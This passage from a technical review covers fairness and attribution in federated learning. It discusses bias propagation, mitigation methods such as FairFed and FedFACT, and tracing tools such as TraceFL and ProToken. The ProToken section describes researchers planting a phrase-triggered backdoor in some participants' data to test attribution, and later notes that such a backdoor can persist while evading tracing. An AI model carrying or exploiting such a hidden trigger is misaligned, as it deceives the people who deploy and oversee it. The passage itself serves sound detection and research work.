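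Averaging might add bias that pooling the data wouldn't, because the average of many separately trained models isn't the same as one model trained on all the data. Safeguards can also add bias, since noise added for privacy tends to harm small groups most, and filters meant to catch attackers can wrongly flag unusual participants.

### The experiment with 51 participants

Chang and Shokri tested whether joining a federation makes a model less fair. They used US census data with 51 participants, one for each state and one for Puerto Rico. Each had 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records. Small neural networks predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, had public health insurance or had a job. For each task, they trained models on each participant's data alone, on all the data pooled, and with federated averaging. They measured the fairness gaps on each participant's test data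 and averaged them. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

In this design, all participants had the same number of records and joined every round, so neither weighting by size nor missed rounds could explain the results. The pooled and federated models also learned from the same records.

The table gives the average local equalised odds gaps. The last row comes from a separate test on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity photographs. In that test, the model predicted age and the researchers divided the photographs at random.

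| Task and groups compared | Alone | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health insurance, sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health insurance, race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age from photographs, sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

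Federated training improved accuracy in every row, for example from 73.8% to 78.5% for income. It also made the income predictions clearly less fair between the sexes. The gap rose by 0.052, while repeated runs typically differed by about 0.007. The gaps fell for health insurance and employment.

Chang and Shokri conclude that the federated algorithm introduces bias beyond what pooled training would produce. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that joining a federation can increase bias. Pooling the data also raised the income gap between the sexes, from 0.146 to 0.177, so about 60% of the increase under federated training did not come from federated averaging. The remaining 0.021 is smaller than the typical variation between the pooled runs, which was 0.030. The demographic parity gap gives somewhat firmer support, at 0.217 for the federated model and 0.203 for the pooled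 one, with much less variation. The results for the photographs and the income gap between races also support the conclusion, because pooling reduced those gaps and federated training didn't. But in the health insurance and employment tasks, the federated models were at least as fair as the pooled ones.

The result doesn't seem limited to federated averaging. Four other algorithms produced income gaps between the sexes of 0.199 to 0.203. A fifth, Scaffold, produced a gap of 0.099, but it was less accurate than the models that participants trained alone.

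Chang and Shokri also ran tests on skin-lesion photographs from four medical centres. At one centre, the difference in accuracy between the sexes was 6 percentage points when the centre trained alone and 13 when it trained in the federation. This is weak evidence that bias spread between centres, because the federated model was probably just badly trained. At all four centres it was less accurate than the model the centre had trained alone, by as much as 18 points.

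### How bias spreads between participants

In the income task, participants whose own models were the most biased tended to get a fairer model by joining the federation, while those whose own models were fairly unbiased tended to get a less fair one. Some of this pattern would appear even if no bias spread, because a participant whose own model was very biased by chance would probably do better with any other model.

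A second test is more convincing. Chang and Shokri recalculated the shared model in each round without participant $i$'s update and checked how this changed the gap for participant $j$. Adding this up over all rounds gives the influence of $i$ on $j$:

$$I_{i,j} = \sum_{t} \Big[\Delta(\theta_{t,-i}, D_j) - \Delta(\theta_t, D_j)\Big]$$

where $\theta_t$ is the shared model after round $t$, $\theta_{t,-i}$ is the same model without $i$'s update and $D_j$ is participant $j$'s data. A negative number means that $i$'s updates made the model less fair for $j$. The participants with the most biased models of their own had the most negative influence on others, and this influence kept growing throughout the training.

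The researchers then looked for the bias inside the model. The network received each person's sex as one of its inputs, and 104 of its 1,792 parameters, about 6%, connected that input to the first layer. Larger values there make the prediction depend more on sex. The bias spread in a cycle:

1. The most biased participant trained the shared model on its own data, which made these parameters larger.
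2. The least biased participant's training made them smaller.
3. The server averaged all the updates, and everyone received the result.
4. The least biased participant therefore began the next round with a model that depended on sex more than its own data would have taught it to.

To check that these parameters mattered, Chang and Shokri changed them in the finished model. Multiplying them by 0.1 cut the equalised odds gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and reduced accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96, close to the maximum, and reduced accuracy to 67%. Changing the other parameters in the first layer had little effect on the gap.

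This is good evidence about how this model worked, but it may not apply to many others. Sex was a direct input to the model, so it isn't surprising that the parameters that processed it controlled the gap. Lenders often can't use sex or race as an input, but a model can still be biased through related information, such as a postcode that reveals a lot about race. The bias might then be spread over many more parameters. Chang and Shokri left that case for future work.

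### What later experiments found

Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Friends in Unexpected Places*, also trained models on similar census tasks with states as participants, and found a similar pattern. Federated training widened the local demographic parity gap between the sexes for income but narrowed it for employment, where it also narrowed the gap between white and non-white people.

Their explanation concerns the task more than the spread of bias. In most states, only about 10% of the employment records described non-white people with jobs, so a state training alone had too few examples to predict well for them. Learning from other states' data improved both accuracy and fairness. Men's and women's employment records were similar enough that a more accurate model also treated the sexes more fairly. But many more men than women had high incomes, so a more accurate model of income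 favoured men more. This fits Chang and Shokri's finding that pooling the data also widened the gap between the sexes in income predictions. Bias passing between participants through averaging can't explain that result. Both effects could be real, but the two sets of results come from similar data, so they don't show how common either is elsewhere.

*Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026) suggests that federation isn't the main cause of bias. It compared how well models predicted where people with different tiers of phone would go next. The model trained on pooled data was the most accurate, with a median error of 274 metres, but it was 6.9% less fair than ordinary federated averaging. The study attributes the bias to imbalances in the participants and their data. However, it measured fairness between tiers of phone, so it doesn't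 directly contradict Chang and Shokri's results for sex and race.

The gap also depends on which of several equally good models a federation ends up with. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) sampled 50 models with nearly the same overall performance and measured their demographic parity gaps on five participants' data, using Dutch and US census records. The gaps varied between models, and they varied more for some participants than for others. A bank choosing between two equally accurate models therefore has good reason to test both on its own customers' data.

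Researchers have tested very little of this in real federations. The 51 states never formed a federation, and Hamman and Dutta divided their census data to produce the disparities they wanted to study. Taik and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the 121 papers they reviewed tested their fairness methods on data from a specific field such as healthcare. Only one of the papers on group fairness both started from a real federated problem and tested its method on real federated data.

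## How can bias be reduced when nobody sees all the data?

A bank that finds its loan model rejects too many women can reweight the training records, change the training goal or adjust the finished model's decisions. These methods normally require one party to see every applicant's sex and outcome. In a federation, the participants have to make the correction themselves or send the server enough information to make it, without revealing their records.

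Many methods avoid this problem by working on fairness between participants, which requires no information about anyone's sex or race. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a systematic review, found that 32 of its 38 studies addressed fairness, and 19 dealt with fairness between participants.

### More weight for badly served participants

Federated averaging minimises the average error over all the training records. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, objected that the people who later use the model may not resemble that average, for example because phones that are often online supply more of the data. They proposed preparing for the worst possible mixture of participants:

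$$\min_w \; \max_{\lambda} \; \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(w)$$

Here $L_k$ is the model's loss, or error, on participant $k$'s data, and the shares $\lambda_k$ add up to one. If any mixture is allowed, the worst one puts all the weight on the participant with the highest loss, so the method minimises the highest loss. Training alternates between improving the model for the current mixture and shifting the mixture towards participants with high losses.

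Mohri and colleagues tested this on the Adult census records, treating the 413 people with doctorates as one participant and the 32,148 people without as the other. Accuracy in predicting income rose from 69.6% to 71.5% for people with doctorates and fell from 82.2% to 80.2% for everyone else. Because the second group is so much larger, about 80 people lose a correct prediction for each person with a doctorate who gains one. That might be acceptable if the model kept missing a disease at one small clinic, but it is a large loss for most uses.

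The method is also less suited to phones. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the method's guarantee for new data depends on the smallest number of records any participant holds, and a phone typically has only a few hundred. Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping similar participants into clusters.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed a more gradual version called q-FFL. It raises each participant's loss $F_k$ to the power $q+1$:

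$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1}, \qquad \text{with gradient } \sum_k p_k\,F_k(w)^{q}\,\nabla F_k(w).$$

Each gradient is now multiplied by $F_k^q$ as well as by the usual weight $p_k$. Suppose two participants have equal usual weights and losses of 0.2 and 0.8. With $q = 0$, this is ordinary training. With $q = 1$, the gradients are multiplied by 0.2 and 0.8, so the second participant's counts four times as much. With $q = 2$, it counts 16 times as much. As the second participant's loss falls, so does its extra weight. A very large $q$ gives nearly the same result as Mohri and colleagues' method.

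Each participant scales its own update and sends it to the server with a number that helps set the step size. The server needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of these numbers, so secure aggregation could hide each participant's loss.

In a test with a network of vehicle sensors, setting $q = 5$ raised accuracy for the worst-off tenth of participants from 43.0% to 69.9%, lowered it for the best-off tenth from 95.7% to 94.0%, and barely changed the average. For a model that judged the sentiment of tweets, accuracy for the worst-off tenth rose only from 15.9% to 23.0%. No single value of $q$ is correct, so Li and colleagues suggest training several models with different values and comparing them.

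### From participants to groups of people

Neither method necessarily helps any demographic group. In the previous section's example, the model was right for 95% of men and 70% of women at each of two hospitals. If the hospitals' losses are equal, q-FFL gives them equal weight whatever $q$ is, and predictions for women do not improve. Li and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not correspond to protected groups. A participant's loss may also be high because its records are badly labelled, in which case giving it more weight could make the model worse for others.

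Mohri and colleagues also describe a version that replaces participants with groups, such as men and women, and minimises the loss of the worst-off group. This is called a minimax method, and their census experiment in effect tested one, since its two participants were groups of people. *Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare* (Zhang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) extends the worst-case approach to several levels of fairness at once.

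A minimax method can leave a gap between groups, because its objective is to reduce the worst-off group's loss rather than to make groups equal. If women's predictions can't improve any further, making men's worse wouldn't serve that objective. This seems sensible for a medical diagnosis, where nobody benefits from worse predictions for men, but it would not satisfy a regulator who requires equal approval rates. The method also can't correct biased records, because it measures each group's loss against those same records.

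A minimax method requires participants to know the group of each training record, and the server to know how well the model works for each group. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021) object in *FairFed* that existing federated versions make each participant report its own results for each group. In principle, the server needs only each group's totals across participants, which secure aggregation could supply.

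### When is local correction enough?

The simplest way to reduce a gap between groups is for each participant to correct its own training. For instance, a bank with few records of women who repaid their loans can give those records more weight. The server then averages the updates as usual. This requires no extra communication, but a model that is fair at every bank can still be unfair overall.

In *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023) worked out when correcting bias at each participant separately is enough. For measures such as demographic parity, if no participant's local gap between groups exceeds $\alpha$, the global gap is at most $\alpha + \beta$, where $\beta$ measures how much the participants' populations differ. Suppose women make up 52% of customers at one bank and 48% at another of equal size. For demographic parity, $\beta$ is 0.52/0.48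 − 1, or about 0.08, so local gaps of at most 0.02 keep the global gap to about 0.10. If the shares are instead 90% and 10%, $\beta$ is 8, and the limit is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1.

### FairFed, step by step

FairFed applies bias correction locally and adjusts how much each participant counts. Its main version concerns equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay. The gap is the women's rate minus the men's rate.

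1. Before training, the participants use secure aggregation to find how many women and men in the whole federation would repay.
2. In each round, every participant tests the shared model on its own records. It divides the number of approved women who would repay by the federation's total of such women, does the same for men and subtracts. Secure aggregation adds up the results, which gives the global gap.
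3. Each participant works out how far its local gap is from the global gap. Secure aggregation supplies the average distance.
4. Participants closer to the global gap than average increase their weight, and the others reduce theirs.
5. Each participant trains the model, using whatever local correction it prefers, and multiplies its update by its weight. The server receives only the sum of these updates and the sum of the weights.

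The weight $\bar\omega_k$ changes by

$$\bar\omega_k^{t} = \bar\omega_k^{t-1} - \beta\Big(\Delta_k^t - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i^t\Big), \qquad \Delta_k^t = \big|F_{\text{global}}^t - F_k^t\big|,$$

where $F$ is a gap and $K$ the number of participants. Here $\beta$ is a setting that controls how fast the weights change, unrelated to Wang and colleagues' $\beta$.

Take two banks of equal size, counting only customers who would repay:

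| | Women | Approved | Men | Approved | Local gap | Sent for the global gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 80 | 60 | 20 | 18 | −0.15 | 60/100 − 18/100 = 0.42 |
| Second bank | 20 | 10 | 80 | 64 | −0.30 | 10/100 − 64/100 = −0.54 |

The global gap is 0.42 − 0.54 = −0.12, which matches the banks' combined approval rates of 70% for women and 82% for men. The first bank's gap is 0.03 away from the global gap and the second's is 0.18 away, so the average distance is 0.105. With $\beta = 1$, the first bank's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.575 and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.425.

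The rule gives more weight to participants whose gap is close to the global gap, even if other participants have smaller gaps. If the global gap were −0.30, a bank where the model already treated men and women alike would lose weight to a bank with a gap of −0.30. Ezzeldin and colleagues rely on the local corrections to move the global gap towards zero. Participants also calculate their own weights, so a dishonest one could report too high a weight, and secure aggregation would help hide this.

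In FairFed's tests on the Adult records, men and women were very unevenly spread between participants. FairFed with local reweighting reduced the size of the gap between the sexes from 0.174 to 0.017, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.0%. The best local correction without FairFed left a gap of 0.052. FedFB, which requires separate results for each group, did about as well as FairFed, with a gap of 0.019. On COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to predict reoffending, FairFed reduced the gap between white and non-white defendants only from 0.065 to between 0.037 and 0.057, depending on the local correction. These figures come from the paper's results table, which doesn't support the larger improvements stated in the paper's text.

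Two tests used more natural divisions of the data. With 50 US states and Puerto Rico as participants, the gap between white and non-white people in income predictions was 0.062. Local reweighting raised it slightly to 0.066, while FairFed reduced it to 0.050 with almost no loss of accuracy. With three groups of hospital nurses, FairFed cut the gap between the sexes in stress predictions from 0.199 to 0.004. But the smaller gap is of little use because the resulting model was right only 55.6% of the time, and always guessing "not stressed" would be right about 53% of the time.

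Wang and colleagues propose a more direct approach, FedGFT, which penalizes the global gap during every participant's training. Each participant can calculate its part of the penalty from federation-wide totals. The method works even if one participant has data only on women and another only on men, so that neither has a local gap to correct.

### Setting limits on both gaps

*FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) lets a federation set a limit for the global gap and another for each participant's local gap, then searches for the most accurate decisions within those limits. The method has two versions.

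The first version reduces bias during training. The server keeps a penalty for the global gap, and each participant keeps one for its own gap. While a gap is over its limit, its penalty grows, and mistakes that widen the gap count for more in training. Each participant ends up with its own mix of the shared model and a local one. The method needs each person's sex or race during training but not when making predictions.

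The second version adjusts a trained model's scores before the final decision, without changing the model. A bank might, for example, approve women with a predicted repayment chance above 45% and men above 55%. This takes little communication, because the participants exchange only information about the penalties. But every decision needs the applicant's sex, which lenders often can't use.

Zhang and colleagues prove that both versions approach the best accuracy possible within the limits. For the training version, one part of the remaining error halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Another part depends on how close each round's training comes to the best possible model, and nobody can guarantee that a neural network will come close. The gaps may also exceed the limits on new people. With both limits set to zero on COMPAS, the training version still had a global gap of 0.041 and a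 largest local gap of 0.073 on test data.

The measured results are still good. On the Adult records, with five participants, ordinary federated averaging was 84.5% accurate, with a global demographic parity gap of 0.177 and a largest local gap of 0.231. The training version reduced these gaps to 0.001 and 0.040 at 82.0% accuracy, and the adjustment version reduced them to 0.013 and 0.027 at 82.7%. FairFed reduced them only to 0.098 and 0.143, at 80.7%. This comparison may understate what FairFed can do, because FairFed lost nearly four points of accuracy here but only about half a point in its developers' own tests, which optimised a different fairness measure.

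Control over local gaps seems weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest. In the training version on COMPAS, loosening the local limit from 0 to 0.02 left the largest local gap at 0.073, while loosening the global limit to 0.04 instead raised it to 0.084. In the adjustment version on the Adult records, the largest local gap stayed between 0.025 and 0.028 whatever the limits.

### Separate parameters for each group

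Most of these tests used tables of census or criminal records. *FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from medical images. One part tests glaucoma detection, using data from 16,681 patients at a single eye hospital, Massachusetts Eye and Ear, divided into three simulated sites with somewhat different populations. The other part has 10,000 chest X-rays from each of two real sources, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The researchers compared five existing methods with their own, FairLoRA.

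FairLoRA starts from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, and freezes its original weights. It then trains a small change to them,

$$\Delta W = U\,S_g\,V,$$

in which all groups share $U$ and $V$ but each group $g$ has its own $S_g$, a short set of scaling numbers. A Black patient's scan changes the shared parts and the scaling numbers for Black patients, but not those for other groups. The server averages each group's numbers separately across sites, so a hospital with few Black patients can benefit from scans elsewhere.

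The results on chest X-rays are encouraging. Li, Wen and colleagues measured AUC, or how often the model ranks a patient with the disease above one without it. PromptFL, an existing method that trains only the text prompt, scored 81.7% for White patients and 70.9% for Black patients on the MIMIC-CXR data. FairLoRA scored 85.6% and 82.3%, cutting the gap from 10.8 points to 3.3.

It isn't clear that FairLoRA is fairer on the eye scans. With two-dimensional images at the third site, its AUC was higher than PromptFL's for White patients (78.8% against 75.0%) and Asian patients (81.9% against 72.5%), but lower for Black patients (71.0% against 73.2%). The lower AUC for Black patients could be due to chance, but the share of glaucoma cases detected also differed more between races, with a gap of 28 percentage points for FairLoRA and about 10 for PromptFL.

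Much of the improvement may come from adapting the image model, rather than from using separate parameters for each group. Standard LoRA, which adapts the model in a similar way but has no group-specific parameters, raised overall AUC by about 3% over PromptFL. When the researchers withheld patients' race at prediction time and used a blend of the group-specific parameters based on each group's share of the population, AUC for Black patients fell only from 78.9% to 78.7% on three-dimensional scans. This is useful for a clinic that doesn't record race, but it suggests that the group-specific parameters don't matter much once the model is trained.

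Small groups weaken the evidence further. Only 1.6% of the eye patients preferred Spanish, so each site's test set would have about 18 such patients if they were evenly spread. FairLoRA can also handle only one attribute at a time, so it can't consider Black women separately from Black men and White women.

### A different model for each participant

A federation can also give each participant a personalised model. Participants typically train the shared model further on their own records, or mix it with a local model, as in FedFACT. This can help a hospital with unusual patients without making the model worse elsewhere.

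The evidence that personalisation makes accuracy more even is limited. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues applied the q-FFL idea to a shared model intended as a starting point for personalisation. In a test on handwritten characters, accuracy for the worst-off tenth rose from 61.2% to 62.5%, well within the variation between runs. They report better results from letting each phone choose among several models trained with different values of $q$.

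Personalisation could also bring back bias that the federation had reduced. Chang and Shokri found that joining a federation tended to help the most biased participants, and further training on their own records might undo that benefit. If a hospital has only 20 Black patients, they also gain little from a model fitted mainly to its White patients. So personalisation seems most useful when participants differ from one another, and least useful for a minority that is small at every participant.

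### What averages hide

Once each participant has its own version of the model, nobody may notice that some versions have become worse. Oh and Bui (2026) describe this problem in large pretrained models in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*. Suppose accuracy rises by 1 point for 980 participants and falls by 30 points for the other 20. The average rises by about 0.4 points, so the server's operator would see an improvement. Secure aggregation makes the problem harder to spot because it hides the individual updates that might reveal it.

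Oh and Bui call such widening differences between participants "fairness collapse" and list bias between demographic groups as a separate failure. They also describe models that become overconfident or gradually lose their safety training. Their paper contains no experiments with models, so it doesn't show how often any of this happens.

Standard tests would probably miss bias between demographic groups. Oh and Bui reviewed twelve benchmarks, and none of the six federated ones measured it directly. Three of the six centralised ones did, but they require access to the model that a federation may not allow. The review's ratings are partly a matter of judgement. As a partial remedy, each participant could report which range its accuracy falls in, and secure aggregation could count the participants in each range. The operator might then see, for example, that 20 participants had low accuracy,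 but not which ones.

### Missing or wrong information about people

AFL (agnostic federated learning) and q-FFL don't need to know anyone's sex or race when they compare participants rather than groups. The other methods all need this information for training, and participants often don't have it. Even a participant that has it may hold records from only one group, so it can't measure a gap between groups. In that case, FairFed uses the difference between the participant's accuracy and the federation's, which may be unrelated to discrimination.

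Even a well-kept hospital database has missing entries. In the eye data, 3.7% of patients were recorded as Hispanic and another 3.5% had no recorded ethnicity. If many of that second group were Hispanic, the measured results for Hispanic patients could be quite misleading.

Wrong demographic data can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of men and women and approves 80% of the men and 60% of the women, but its records give the wrong sex for a random 10% of each. The recorded approval rates are then 78% for men and 62% for women, so the gap looks like 16 points instead of 20. If a federation with the same error rate reduced its measured gap to 2 points, the true gap would be 2.5. Errors that aren't random could distort the measured gap more, and might hide it completely.

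### The methods compared

In the table, "gap" means equal opportunity for FairFed and demographic parity for FedFACT.

| Method | Aim | Shared besides ordinary updates | Sex or race needed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL (Mohri and colleagues) | Lowest loss for the worst-off participant or group | Losses of each participant or group | Only when comparing such groups, for training | Adult: accuracy 69.6% → 71.5% with a doctorate, 82.2% → 80.2% without |
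| q-FFL (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues) | More even accuracy across participants | A number that helps set the step size | No | Vehicle sensors: worst-off tenth 43.0% → 69.9% |
| FairFed (Ezzeldin and colleagues) | Smaller global gap | Group totals, gaps, accuracy and weights, all through secure sums | For training | US states: gap 0.062 → 0.050, accuracy 80.0% → 79.9% |
| FedFACT, during training (Zhang and colleagues) | Limits on global and local gaps | Changes to the global penalty | For training | Adult: global gap 0.177 → 0.001, accuracy 84.5% → 82.0% |
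| FedFACT, after training (Zhang and colleagues) | Limits on global and local gaps | Changes to the global penalty | For training and every prediction | Adult: global gap 0.177 → 0.013, accuracy 84.5% → 82.7% |
| FairLoRA (Li, Wen and colleagues) | Accurate predictions for each group | Separate scaling numbers for each group | For training; optional for predictions | MIMIC-CXR: White–Black AUC difference 3.3 points, against 10.8 for PromptFL |

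## Can a prediction be traced to the participants who shaped it?

When the six hospitals' chest X-ray model misses a visible tumour, as in the example near the start, the patient's doctors may want to know which hospitals' data led to the error. Nobody can search all the hospitals' training scans for similar cases. But the server received each hospital's weights, unless secure aggregation hid them, and combined them by a known rule. It can use the weights and the rule to estimate how much each hospital contributed to the prediction.

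### Splitting a neuron's input

Federated averaging makes every weight in the shared model a weighted average of the participants' weights. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so the total splits in the same way:

$$w \cdot x = \sum_k p_k\,(w_k \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ stands for the neuron's inputs, $w$ for its weights in the shared model, $w_k$ for the weights participant $k$ returned, and $p_k$ for that participant's share of the records. Each term on the right is one participant's contribution, and the terms add up exactly to the total.

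Suppose two hospitals have equal numbers of records and a neuron receives the inputs (1, 2). The first hospital returned the weights (0.2, 0.9) and the second returned (0.6, −0.1). Their contributions are

- first hospital: 0.5 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 2) = 1.0
- second hospital: 0.5 × (0.6 × 1 − 0.1 × 2) = 0.2

The shared model has the average weights, (0.4, 0.4), so its prediction is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2, the sum of the two.

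Some neurons hardly affect the prediction, so the server multiplies each contribution by the neuron's gradient, which here means how fast the score for the predicted answer changes as the neuron's output rises. With a gradient of 0.5, the contributions become 0.5 and 0.1. The softmax formula then turns these into percentages by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. The first hospital gets $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5}+e^{0.1})$, or about 60%, and the second gets about 40%.

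These percentages rank the hospitals by contribution, but they don't measure each hospital's share of the prediction. The first hospital contributed five times as much as the second, but its percentage, 60%, is only one and a half times as high. If both scores were ten times larger, the ranking would stay the same, but softmax would give 98% and 2%.

### From one neuron to a whole network

Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, apply this calculation to entire networks that sort images or texts into categories:

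1. The server runs the input through the shared model and records what every neuron receives and puts out.
2. It calculates each neuron's gradient.
3. It splits each neuron's total into the participants' contributions and multiplies them by the gradient.
4. It adds up each participant's results over all neurons, counting later layers more heavily because they usually matter more for the final answer.
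5. It converts the totals into percentages and ranks the participants.

Participant $k$'s total is

$$T_k = p_k \sum_j \beta_j\, c_j\,(w_{k,j} \cdot x_j)$$

where $c_j$ is the gradient of neuron $j$ and $\beta_j$ the extra weight for its layer. The whole process takes about 3.7 seconds per prediction.

The split is exact for one neuron but not for the whole prediction. After the first layer, a neuron's inputs come from other neurons that all the participants shaped, and TraceFL treats those inputs as fixed. The gradient also measures only the effect of a small change.

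TraceFL also splits the full weights that participants return, not just their changes. Suppose the round in the example began with the weights (0.4, 0.2). If the second hospital had returned these unchanged, its contribution would have been 0.5 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.4, twice what it got for training. Participants therefore get credit for what the model learned in earlier rounds, perhaps from others. This credit is the same for everyone if all participants count equally in the average, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but otherwise it can favour the larger ones.

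### What 99% accuracy means

Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL on four networks and six datasets, including abdominal scans and images of colon tissue. The largest network was the original 2018 GPT, with 117 million parameters. The server usually picked ten participants per round from a pool of 100 to 1,000. When the shared model's prediction was correct, TraceFL identified a responsible participant 99.1% of the time.

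However, the researchers counted TraceFL's answer as correct if the top-ranked participant had any training data with the predicted label. Suppose the model labels a tissue image "mucus", and six of the ten participants have images of mucus. Any of the six would count as correct, so guessing at random would succeed 60% of the time. The researchers divided the data unevenly, so many participants probably lacked some labels. But a hospital with one mucus image counts as much as one with thousands, so the 99% doesn't show that TraceFL can tell which of the six had the most influence.

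In a more demanding test, the researchers made one of ten participants faulty by changing one of its labels to another, for example by marking cancer-associated tissue as fat. TraceFL traced the shared model's errors to that participant 99.3% of the time across 18 settings, compared with 10% for guessing. FedDebug, an older tool from the same team, found the faulty participant 32% of the time across the 12 settings that used images, the only kind of data it can handle.

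This comparison is uneven because *FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) was built to find faulty participants, not to trace predictions. It feeds random images to every participant's model and records which neurons respond. Then it leaves out one participant at a time and counts the neurons that respond in all the remaining models. The participant whose removal gives the highest count is presumed faulty.

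In its developers' tests, FedDebug found a single faulty participant every time and was 90.3% accurate when there were several. But in those tests, all of a faulty participant's labels were wrong. When only 40% were wrong, accuracy fell to about 58% with one network and 88% with another. In the comparison with TraceFL, only one kind of label was wrong, and the participants' data differed a lot. Under those conditions, FedDebug can mistake a hospital with unusual patients for a faulty one. On the colon images, its accuracy was 0% when participants' data differed most and 69% when they differed least. The 32% therefore doesn't show that the task is hard, although TraceFL's result is still good.

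### Tracing generated text

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and there is no list of labels to check against. Splitting every neuron for every token would also take too long, since a 100-token answer from a model with a billion parameters and five participants would require about 500 billion calculations.

In January 2026, Gill, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *ProToken*, reduced this by examining only two layers in each of the model's last few blocks. For each token, the server takes one of these layers and swaps in a participant's weights, but keeps the input that the layer received in the shared model. It multiplies the layer's output $h_i$ by the gradient $g$ of the token's score, and adds up the results:

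$$P_i = \sum_{\text{tokens}}\; \sum_{\text{layers}} h_i \cdot g$$

Softmax then turns these totals into percentages. Unlike TraceFL's formula, this one omits each participant's weight in the average. That made no difference in the tests, where all participants had the same number of records, but it could understate the influence of a hospital with ten times as many records as the others.

Testing such a method is difficult because nobody knows which participant shaped a given response. A model's advice about migraines might come from any of the hospitals, or from the public text it learned from before the federation. The researchers therefore planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Two of six participants trained on prompts that contained an odd phrase and were always paired with the same refusal to answer. When the finished model responded to the phrase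 with this refusal, it must have learned to do so from one of those two.

ProToken ranked one of the two first in 98.62% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of four small models and four subjects. Individual results ranged from 40% to 100%, which isn't surprising with only five test prompts per combination. With 55 participants, 25 of whom had the backdoor in their data, accuracy was 92.0% for one model and 95.2% for another.

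ProToken clearly does better than guessing, which would be right 33% of the time in the small federation and about 45% in the large one. Most of this advantage seems to depend on the gradient. In a separate test of one layer at a time, average accuracy was 66.3% with the gradient and 35.7% without it. The lower figure is about what guessing would achieve, though Gill and colleagues regard it as a meaningful signal.

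These results are good evidence that ProToken can find the source of a planted behaviour, which would help after an attack. They are much weaker evidence that it can trace ordinary answers. The refusal was a fixed sentence that some participants trained on repeatedly and the others never saw, whereas all six hospitals might have records that shaped the advice about migraines.

### Only the latest round

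Both methods use the weights that participants returned in the latest round, so they can only identify participants who took part in it. If one of 55 participants plants a backdoor and the server picks ten participants at random for each round, the culprit has about an 82% chance of missing the final round. In that case, the finished model may still contain the backdoor, but ProToken would rank an innocent participant first.

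The test with 55 participants hardly covers this problem, because 25 of them were culprits and only about one round in a thousand would include no culprit. TraceFL's tests could miss the problem too, because naming a participant with images of mucus counts as correct even if the model learned to recognise mucus from others many rounds earlier.

When every hospital joins every round, the hospital responsible for a prediction is always among the candidates, but its earlier updates have also affected what the other hospitals learned afterward. *Split Federated Unlearning* (2026) proves a related result for a type of federated learning in which the participants and the server each train part of the model. Removing only a participant's final update does not generally produce the same model as training without that participant.

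Both methods also need each participant's individual update, which secure aggregation hides. However, *FedAttr* (2026) estimates one participant's update by comparing the summed updates of different groups.

### Would the prediction have been different?

Even a perfect split of the latest round would not show what would have happened without a participant. In the example with two hospitals, leaving one out means that the other's weights count fully:

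| | Contribution to the total of 1.2 | Total without this hospital |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Second hospital | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The second hospital's contribution is positive, but the total would have been higher without it. If the model predicts a tumour only when this total is above 1.5, it predicts none because the second hospital took part. TraceFL would still rank the first hospital highest.

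A server can test a participant's influence directly by leaving out its update and averaging the others. *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) uses this method to judge how useful participants are. A participant was helpful in a round if the model's error rises without its update, and redundant or harmful otherwise. Chang and Shokri used the same idea to find out whose updates spread bias. The server could also run the test on a single X-ray, but each test would cover only one round. If a hospital had never joined, the others would have started every later round from different weights and sent different updates.

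The most direct way to test a tracing method is to retrain the model without the data it identifies. *DATE-LM* (2025) does this for language models outside federated learning. It adds false facts to the training data, removes the ten examples that a tracing method ranks highest for each one, retrains the model and checks how often it still repeats the false facts. The TraceFL and ProToken papers report no such test, which would be hard to run in a federation because all the participants would have to train again.

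Retraining doesn't give a simple yes or no either, because training twice on identical data generally produces two different models, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out. Suppose a federation trains 20 models with a hospital's data and 20 without, and 18 of the first group and 5 of the second mark the X-ray as clear. The hospital's data raised the chance of this error from 25% to 90%, but nobody can be certain that the data caused the error in the model the doctors used. *f-INE* (2025) warns that if influence scores change from one training run to the next, removing the most influential data may not change the model predictably.

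The answer also depends on which change is being considered. The federation could leave the hospital out, correct its labels or give it less weight, and the most influential hospital might be different for each change. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) argues that tracing methods often disagree because they consider different changes, rather than because their estimates are inaccurate.

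### Cause, responsibility and blame

Leaving out one participant at a time can fail to reveal the cause of an error when several participants made the same mistake. Suppose the X-ray model misses the tumour whenever at least two of the six hospitals have mislabelled similar scans, and four of them have. Leaving out any one of the four would still leave three, so the model would still miss the tumour and the test would not identify any of the four as a cause.

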